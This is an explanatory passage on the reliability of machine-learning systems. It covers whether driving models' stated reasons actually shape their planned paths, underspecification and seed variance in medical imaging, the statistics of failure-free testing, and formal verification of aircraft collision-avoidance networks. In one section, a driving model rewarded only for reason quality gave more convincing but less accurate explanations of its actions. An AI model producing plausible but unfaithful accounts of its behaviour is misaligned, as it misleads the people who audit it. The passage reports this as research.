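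Training requires examples of driving with reasons attached. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that NVIDIA produced 700,000 of them, and recommends that people write or check roughly a tenth of such data. OpenAI's GPT-5 labels the rest, following a procedure similar to the one human annotators use. The annotators first watch the two seconds before a decision and mark what could have influenced it, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list that includes yielding, changing lanes and stopping for a school bus, and write a sentence linking the decision to causes they have already marked. Marking the causes first keeps later events out of the explanation.

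These labels are an observer's explanation of someone else's driving, so an annotator may identify a plausible cause when the driver braked for another reason. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to check the labels by asking it true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its answers agreed with those of human reviewers 92 per cent of the time.

The model first learns to imitate the reasons and the paths together. During reinforcement learning, it then produces several answers for each scene, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. For one reward, a separate AI model scores each reason from 0 to 5 on how well it agrees with the reference. A second reward is 1 if the reason matches the path and 0 if not. To check this, a program translates the path into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour stated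 in the text. A third reward penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human's path.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model:

| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Reasons that match the path | Distance from the human's path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
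| Also with a reward for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Also with a reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons made the explanations more convincing but less accurate about what the car was about to do. A developer who looked only at the quality score would have thought the model had become easier to understand. Rewarding explanations for matching the car's actions corrected this, although the gains are probably somewhat inflated because the same AI model scored the reasons and supplied the reward.

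Training a model to give reasons also seems to improve its driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the closest of its six proposed paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human's, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 difficult AlpaSim scenarios, the car left the road in 11 per cent of cases, down from 17 per cent. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference of about one scenario. These gains do not establish that the model uses its stated reasons when it drives, because writing explanations during training may only have taught it to use more relevant parts of the scene.

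### Removing the reasons

A driving model's stated reason can match its planned path even if the planner doesn't use the text, because the camera images affect both and are therefore a confounder. Testing whether the reason influences the path requires an intervention, in which researchers change the reason, keep the images the same, and measure whether the path changes.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) did this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* and also trained versions of a model with different information removed. They took about 50,000 driving scenes from nuPlan, another collection of real driving, and had GPT-4.1 write a reason for each human driver's path. They then trained a vision-language model with 7 billion weights on these scenes and scored its plans out of 100.

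| Information available to the model | Score on recordings | Score in closed-loop simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, speed, past positions and navigation, with reasons | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same, without reasons | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No images and no reasons | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and speed with reasons, but no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images with reasons only | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Everything, with a contradictory decision inserted into the reason | 92.4 | 92.2 |

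Removing the reasons made no difference, and neither did replacing the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene. Removing the car's speed, past positions and navigation lowered the scores sharply. The researchers also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model wrote a reason that was correct for the scene and then planned a path in the direction of the false history.

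The third row also shows a weakness in the simulation. A car without cameras would soon crash in real traffic, yet this model did as well as the others in a closed-loop test. The scores cover only three seconds, and other road users do not react, so the car probably has too little time to get into trouble. A closed-loop test has to last long enough, and include enough situations where the speed and past positions are misleading, for the lack of cameras to lower the score.

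Song and colleagues conclude that the stated reasons are a by-product of training. They also found that reinforcement learning did not connect the reasons to the plans. But they rewarded accurate position, accurate speed and the correct output format, not agreement between reason and path, so their result is weak evidence about NVIDIA's approach.

### Editing the reasons of finished models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that other groups had already trained. They left the images unchanged, edited the reason that the model had written, and had the model plan again. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. For each scene they therefore also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

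effect of an edit = (path change after the edit) − (path change after a paraphrase)

The path change is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results for three of the models on NVIDIA's public driving data.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
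|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | less than 0.01 m |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA reacted more to the absence of a proper text than to the text's content. Rewriting the text to call for a different action had no measurable effect on ORION, the fourth model. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, with effects 14 to 19 per cent as large as that of blanking the cameras. This is the best evidence so far that a stated reason can influence a path. Deleting the reason had almost no effect on this model, presumably because a correct reason mostly repeats what the images already show,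 while a false one can still mislead the planner.

The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test had learned only by imitation. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design, but NVIDIA also trained it with reinforcement learning. The average effect of the three changes of meaning was 0.57 metres for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.22 metres for Alpamayo-R1, which suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen the connection that Song and colleagues failed to create.

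A second experiment tested whether the models' stated reasons depend on what is in the scene. The researchers digitally removed the object that a model had named, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. None of the three models in the table still cited the missing object, so their stated reasons depended on the images. However, the planned path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from moving right around a truck to moving left because of another vehicle, but its planned path stayed almost the same.

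The researchers also compared unedited reasons with unedited paths. When AutoVLA's stated reason included a planned move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from the other. The path matched the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than a coin toss.

This comparison alone would rank the models in the wrong order by how much their stated reasons affect their paths. AutoVLA's reasons usually match its paths but barely influence them, possibly because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which can determine both. The Alpamayo figures may look worse than they should, because many of the manoeuvres these models describe are brief shifts within a lane. A car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns, or that is on a right-hand bend, can easily end up on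 the right.

### Conflicting results and missing tests

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, got a different result for Alpamayo-1.5. When they replaced the model's reasons with others that called for contradictory behaviour, its path did not change. However, they tried this on a single scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues drew on a set of 349 driving events and repeated each test with three random seeds. The result from Manalu and colleagues deserves more weight, though an average effect can hide scenes like this one, where changing the reason has no effect.

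The main part of *CausalDriveBench* tests whether 13 models can identify which objects in a scene affect the car. At a green light, for example, the light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter only if they stepped into the road, and a parked car on the far side is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of 7,285 questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how accurately they planned paths (the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1).

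Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing and 34 points below the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues paired it with. Formatting may explain some of this gap, since they marked answers wrong if their program could not read them. But the gap suggests that training a model to drive can weaken its ability to answer questions about driving, which an investigator would depend on when questioning the model after a crash.

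Manalu and colleagues measured how an edit changed a single plan on recorded data, as did Chembu and colleagues. A car makes many new plans during a manoeuvre, so a shift of half a metre might disappear with the next plan or grow with each new one. Song and colleagues tested contradictory reasons in closed loop, but their scores cover only three seconds. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that state their reasons, calls for closed-loop tests of whether the reasons affect behaviour. It proposes that removing a critical object from the reason should change the path predictably.

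Investigators could apply the same method to a crash if they had access to the model and the car's stored sensor data. They could remove the pedestrian from the images, or change the stated reason, and check whether the planned path changes. Models like Alpamayo-R1 generate the path from random noise, so the same images can produce different paths. Investigators would therefore also need the original noise, or would have to repeat the calculation many times. The car's log would have to include this data as well as the stated reason, because the reason can describe the scene correctly and still have had little influence on where the car went.

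## Medical imaging models with equal test scores and different behaviour

Training a network twice on the same data usually produces two different models. One reason is the random seed, which made otherwise identical driving networks behave differently in experiments by Codevilla and colleagues. Medical imaging models trained on the same data can have the same test score but differ in how well they work for some patients, and the developer then has no reason to suspect the difference.

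The main study of this problem, known as underspecification, is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022). To find out whether the differences between copies matter, they ran each pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) several times, changing only the seed. They then gave each copy stress tests, which measure performance in conditions that the standard test does not cover.

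### Retinal cameras and skin types

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. They tested the copies on images from five types of camera, one of which was absent from the training data. The copies had nearly the same AUC on the standard test, but their scores varied more on images from the unfamiliar camera.

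Part of that spread is probably noise. Only 287 images came from the unfamiliar camera, compared with 3,712 from familiar ones, according to the 2020 preprint. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it is about √(3,712/287) = 3.6 times as large for the unfamiliar camera. Scores would have varied more on that camera's images even if all ten copies had been equally good.

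D'Amour and colleagues provided more convincing evidence by comparing the calibration of two copies of the model. Calibration is how well predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease. It was almost identical for the two copies on each familiar camera but clearly different on the fifth, unfamiliar one. A clinic that referred everyone above a fixed risk score could therefore refer different numbers of patients depending on which copy it used.

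Another pipeline recognised skin conditions from photographs. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy for patients with particular skin types varied more. This evidence is weaker because the analysis was exploratory and the variation looked systematic only for type IV on a six-step scale from lightest to darkest. Some of the skin-type labels may also be wrong, since trained laypeople estimated them from photographs.

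Both pipelines were research projects and were not in clinical use. The effect was easier to measure on ImageNet, where D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy that did well on pixelated images could do badly on blurred or low-contrast ones. Larger networks first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern.

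The seed also affected models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Some copies relied more than others on operational signals, such as when staff order a test, and less on signs of the patient's physical condition. Operational signals, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study, can stop being predictive when a hospital changes its routine.

### Why the score leaves behaviour open

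D'Amour and colleagues introduce the idea with a textbook model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − γ, so the first weeks of data reveal the difference between the two rates but very little about each rate separately. The largest share of the population that is infected at the same time depends on their ratio, R = β/γ:

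peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

In an invented example, a transmission rate of 0.3 per day and a recovery rate of 0.1 make early infections double every 3.5 days, and so do rates of 0.6 and 0.4. At the peak, 30 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and 6 per cent in the second. A program that fits the model to early data may return either pair of rates, depending on its starting values.

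Many different settings of a neural network's parameters can produce the same score on a standard test. Two copies of a model can use different features of the retina and still agree on nearly every image from familiar cameras. If a clinic needs the model to work on a new camera, developers have to build that requirement into the training or the tests. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

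This differs from the hospital shortcut in chest X-rays, where recognising the hospital raised the score, so training favoured it in every copy. In an underspecified pipeline, models with and without a given weakness score equally well, and chance determines which one the developer gets. Retraining helps to distinguish the two problems. If every copy fails a stress test in the same way, the data or the training objective is probably at fault. If only some copies fail, the pipeline can already produce a better model with the same test score, and the developer needs a way to identify it.

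Trial-and-error development makes this recognition unlikely. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, lists choices such as network type, learning rate, loss weighting and stopping rule, and estimates, without supporting data, that a typical applied project involves at least fifty. Even with only two options each, fifty choices would allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, and developers can try only a tiny fraction of them. When two settings get the same validation score, developers have no evidence for preferring either, even if one works much better on the new camera. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* makes the general point that validation on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

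### How much identical training runs vary

Training runs can differ widely in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its own actions. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that a reader could have taken them for different algorithms. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports that the Go-playing program MiniGo needed very different amounts of training to reach the same level, even with a fixed seed.

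Pham, Qian and colleagues trained six image networks 16 times each for their 2020 paper, *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. One small network failed to learn in four runs, with accuracies below 20 per cent, but reached 99 per cent in its best run. Another small network's accuracy ranged from 87.8 to 98.6 per cent, even after the researchers excluded such failures.

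Fixing every seed did not make the runs identical. Graphics processors carry out many additions in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run. Each addition involves rounding, so (A + B) + C can differ slightly from A + (B + C), and training can amplify the difference. With fixed seeds, a larger network's overall accuracy still varied between 77.3 and 80.2 per cent. Its accuracy on pictures of camels, the most extreme of 100 classes, varied between 38.1 and 90.5 per cent. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that such low-level effects can matter as much as changing all the starting weights. Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8 per cent were unaware of this kind of variation or unsure whether it existed.

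*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement. They trained 28 combinations of network and image collection 100 times each, with low-level randomness switched off so that only the seed varied. Across the combinations, the gap between the worst and best run ranged from 0.88 to 9.02 percentage points. The table shows a selection of the results.

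| Network | Images | Starting weights | Mean accuracy | Gap between worst and best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | Small photographs, 10 classes | Random | 93.6% | 1.0 points |
| ResNet56 | Small photographs, 100 classes | Random | 67.9% | 6.6 points |
| ResNet101 | Flowers | Random | 81.0% | 9.0 points |
| Vision transformer | Flowers | Random | 63.7% | 6.2 points |
| Vision transformer | Flowers | Pretrained | 99.6% | 0.9 points |
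| Vision transformer | Aerial photographs | Random | 88.4% | 4.5 points |
| Vision transformer | Aerial photographs | Pretrained | 98.3% | 2.6 points |

Pretrained networks, which had already learned from other images, varied less. Across the image models, Coakley and Gundersen found no reliable relationship between mean accuracy and the gap. Small test sets explain only some of the variation. The flower test had 1,020 images. If the seed had only changed the answer on each image independently, the standard deviation for ResNet101 would have been at most 1.2 points. It was 1.8, so some copies must have been better than others overall.

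For medical images, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from earlier studies that had retrained models with different seeds. The standard deviations ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scales that run from 0 to 1. The team then calculated how this affects claims that one model beats another. If δ is the standard deviation due to the seed, the uncertainty about the difference between models A and B is

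SE² = SE²(test cases) + δ²(A) + δ²(B)

More test cases shrink only the first term. With δ = 0.01 for both models, the uncertainty never falls below √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.014. For 95 per cent confidence that A is better, its lead must therefore be at least 1.645 × 0.014 = 0.023. Sanchez and colleagues caution that the values of δ come from test sets with fewer than 200 cases and may be lower on larger test sets.

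Some recent medical models vary much less. *Nanopath* (2026), which covers models for tissue slides, reports standard deviations of 0.0023 and 0.0004 for two training recipes, though from only three seeds each. *Eddeep* (2026) describes a network that corrects distortions in brain scans. One of its six training runs took 47 passes through the data to start improving, while most took 4 to 12, but all six ended at nearly the same error. These results are reassuring about average performance but are weak evidence about behaviour in new conditions, because the ten retinal models also had similar average performance.

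### The best of fifty attempts

Random variation also makes the winning score too high. Suppose that a developer tries fifty configurations, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and tests them on 1,000 cases. The standard deviation of a single score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 points.

If the configurations make their errors independently, the highest of fifty scores will on average be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 90 + 2.25 × 0.95 = 92.1 per cent. The configuration with that score is no better than the other 49, and its expected score on new cases is 90 per cent. This overstatement of 2.1 points would fall to 0.7 points with 10,000 test cases, or rise to about 3 points with the original test set and 1,000 configurations.

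In practice the errors are not independent, because all the configurations are tested on the same cases. Suppose that 850 cases are so clear that every configuration gets them right, 50 are so hard that every configuration gets them wrong, and each configuration has a 50 per cent chance of getting each of the remaining 100 right. The average is still 90 per cent. The scores can differ only on those 100 cases, so their standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 cases, or 0.5 points. The expected best score falls to 91.1 per cent.

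Using the same test cases for all fifty scores can cause a different error, unrelated to selection. If the test set happens to contain too many clear cases, every score will be too high, and comparing the scores will not reveal the error.

In practice, a high score partly reflects real differences in quality between configurations, but the developer cannot tell from the score alone how much is luck. Even without deliberate tuning, reporting the best of five seeds, as Codevilla and colleagues did in one comparison, exaggerates the result by about 1.2 standard deviations.

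### Countermeasures and their limits

The simplest remedy for the selection effect is a test set that nobody uses until the developers have chosen the final model. This works only once, because if they go back to tuning after a disappointing result, the set becomes part of the selection. An unused set from the usual cameras also doesn't test the model on the new camera.

Training with several seeds shows how much a result depends on chance, but a handful of runs can miss a rare defect. If one run in twenty produces a dangerous model, there is a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) that five runs will produce none. An average over seeds also describes the training procedure, while a hospital needs evidence about the particular model it installs.

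D'Amour and Heller recommend writing down stress tests, based on the requirements, for any model intended for real use. If a retinal model must work on every camera in a clinic, for example, each camera needs its own test with a stated minimum score. Such tests are the most direct answer to underspecification, but they cover only the conditions someone thought of, and the ImageNet results suggest that passing one is a poor predictor of passing another. D'Amour and Heller expect that developers will have to revise the tests as requirements and the world change.

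Choosing the copy that does best on a stress test also brings back the selection effect, often more strongly because stress tests tend to be small. With 287 images and ten copies that are all 90 per cent accurate, the best score would be up to 2.7 points too high. Developers therefore need new images from the same camera to confirm their choice.

An ensemble averages the outputs of several copies, which reduces the effect of any single seed. In the results Sanchez and colleagues collected, ensembles cut the standard deviation from 0.024 to 0.005 for one task involving cancer in the lymph nodes, and from 0.022 to 0.012 for pancreatic cancer. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) found that runs of a brain-scan model performed about equally well, and proposes using the variation between them in an ensemble. Averaging only cancels errors that differ between copies, so it does not remove a shortcut that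 all of them use.

Developers can also record every configuration they try. A reviewer who knows that a score of 92 per cent was the best of fifty can discount it. Certification usually requires records of data and configurations anyway. These records do not show how the rejected models would have behaved on the new camera, unless the developers tested them on it or kept their weights so that they could be tested later.

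Every retrained model needs the full set of tests again, even if the code and data are unchanged. Pham and colleagues showed that fixing the seeds is not enough to reproduce a model. Coakley and Gundersen got repeatable runs by forcing the software to use deterministic operations. This is useful for investigating a fault, but the repeated result is still arbitrary. An approval should therefore apply to a specific set of weights rather than to the training procedure that produced them.

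### What a test without failures can prove

Even a perfectly clean test result supports only a limited claim. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

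After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Making no errors on the 287 images from the unfamiliar retinal camera would only rule out error rates above about 1 per cent. If one of n trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

In medical tests, often only a small share of the trials are relevant. To show that a model misses fewer than 1 per cent of patients with a disease, a developer needs to test it on 300 such patients with no misses. If 1 per cent of the people screened have the disease, finding 300 patients requires screening about 30,000 people.

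The number of trials needed becomes impractical for rare accidents. Showing an error rate of one in a billion, the baseline that the National Academies committee used, would take 3 billion trials without a failure. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show that an automated car is no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in October 2025, this would take almost three years.

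The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes during those years. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that such arguments normally require independent trials, an unchanged system and constant conditions of use. Strictly speaking, the count must restart whenever the software is updated or the network is retrained, so Waymo's first 100 million miles were weak evidence about its later faulty release.

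Zhao and colleagues propose combining test results with confidence gained during development. They make only limited assumptions about the failure rate and calculate the worst case that fits them. Suppose engineers need 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The simple bound requires 3,000 trials without a failure. If the engineers are already 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst-case calculation requires only about 830. If they are just 50 per cent confident, it requires about 3,270, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed. The engineers would have to justify their initial confidence with evidence from development, such as a formal proof about how the network behaves.

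## Formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Unlike testing alone, formal verification can rule out failures for a stated set of inputs, because a proof covers even the inputs that nobody tested. One of the most popular benchmarks for verification is a group of small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near.

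### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu chooses among five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Its designers calculated the best advice for many situations in advance and stored it in a table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

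The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 units each, and outputs a score for each piece of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 weights.

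The table used only these seven numbers as context, and it gives a reference answer for each entry. Engineers can therefore compare the networks' outputs with exact answers, which they lack for a network that recognises pedestrians.

### From a requirement to a search

A verifier needs a property, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns a distant, slow intruder:

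- Inputs: distance ≥ 55,948 ft, own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s, intruder's speed ≤ 60 ft/s
- Output: score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500

The two angles can have any value. The verifier searches for an input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. If it finds one, engineers can run this counterexample on the network. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range. The search can also run out of time before doing either.

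The search is hard because each unit applies a non-linear function, in these networks the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then outputs z if z is positive (the active case) and 0 otherwise (the inactive case). Each case is linear, so once the case is fixed for every unit, the whole network reduces to linear equations, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly decide whether a violating input exists. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only about 20 hidden units.

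### A network with two units

The example network of Katz and colleagues is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose that x is an intruder's sideways position in miles, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The network calculates

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

so y is the sideways distance. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. The search for a violation, y > 1, has four cases:

| Unit a | Unit b | Possible x | Output y | Can y exceed 1? |
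|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 | 0 | No |
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | No |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 | No |

No case allows a violation, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many values of x.

A good verifier does not have to check all four cases. If unit a is assumed to be active, x cannot be negative, so −x cannot be positive and b must be 0, so the verifier does not have to split b separately. Similarly, in the larger ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units often settled all the others.

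Their algorithm, Reluplex, also puts off splitting for as long as it can. Suppose that the question is whether any x from 0 to 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex treats the number going into each unit and the number coming out as separate variables, starts with everything at 0, and repairs one broken condition at a time:

1. The output y must be at least 0.5, so set y to 0.5.
2. Since y = a + b, set a to 0.5.
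3. Unit a outputs 0.5 but its input is still 0, so set that input to 0.5.
4. The input of unit a is x, so set x to 0.5.
5. The input of unit b is −x, so set it to −0.5. The unit's output of 0 is already correct.

Every condition now holds, so Reluplex has found the answer, x = 0.5, without splitting any unit. In a large network, one repair often breaks another condition, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases once it has repaired that unit five times.

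Most of the leading tools today work with bounds instead. The crudest bound in the example is that a and b are each at most 1, so y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. A straight line gives a better one. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y = a + b ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

and the proof is complete with no splits at all. Tools of this kind carry such lines through the network layer by layer on graphics processors, and split only where the bounds remain too loose.

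### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times are totals for all the networks that gave an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
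| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
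| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The violation in the eighth row was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

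The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so if they last advised a turn, they may advise it again even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was in the property. Experts had written a requirement that they did not want to enforce, even though the networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input never change the network's answer. For an input x and a limit δ, the network must give the same advice for every x′ with

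|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for each of its numbers i.

At one of the five test points, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an input change of at most 0.05 that altered the network's advice, and 10 minutes to prove that no change of up to 0.025 would. At another point, it took four hours to prove that no change of up to 0.1 would alter the advice, compared with six seconds for changes of up to 0.01. Allowing larger changes leaves more units undecided, so Reluplex has more cases to search.

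### Rounding errors

These proofs assume that the network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round, both when they run the network and when they run the verifier. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and restored the equations whenever it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee them, so Reluplex could still report a false property as proved, though this is unlikely.

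Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that whether a counterexample very close to the boundary counts as valid can still depend on the order in which a program does its additions. In earlier years the organisers tolerated small deviations, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both results could be correct under the rules. The organisers now check every counterexample in one fixed software environment. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but an aircraft's computer may round differently.

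Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers rejected 94 answers from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, they want each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

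### From one decision to a whole encounter

A more serious gap is that all ten properties concern a single decision, whereas a collision results from a sequence of decisions and the movement of two aircraft. The third property in the table covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the aircraft approaching each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. They meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time, the strongest turn moves an aircraft flying at 980 feet per second sideways by only

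½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet

where 0.052 is 3 degrees in radians. Two aircraft at the same altitude have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other. The networks satisfy this property, but by then their advice can no longer prevent one.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used closed-loop verification to examine whole encounters. As in a closed-loop driving test, each decision affects the next input. They assumed favourable conditions in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice immediately.

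Bak and Tran's method avoids reasoning about ReLU units by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, which a computer can try. To limit that number, Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards. For each group of similar collisions, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, kept the states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision, and repeated the step. If no earlier state remains, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, the path is a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

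A coarse grid gave 1,267,200 groups to check. The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, a fast intruder comes into range and the system orders a turn at once, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the aircraft back into that path.

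In a third encounter, lasting 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. None of the single-decision properties would have exposed the problem, because each decision may look reasonable by itself.

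Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Developers had evaluated the original networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. When Bak and Tran ran batches of that size under their own assumptions, each batch averaged 17 near collisions if the aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 if the altitude difference was changing. The backward search also found collisions at far higher aircraft speeds than any of the simulations did.

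For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the same method proved that no collision was possible, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. This guarantee applies only if the real aircraft also rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran think certifiers might welcome the rounding, because the networks would then behave like a large lookup table. The analysis also checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.4 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time in between.

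### What verifiers can handle now

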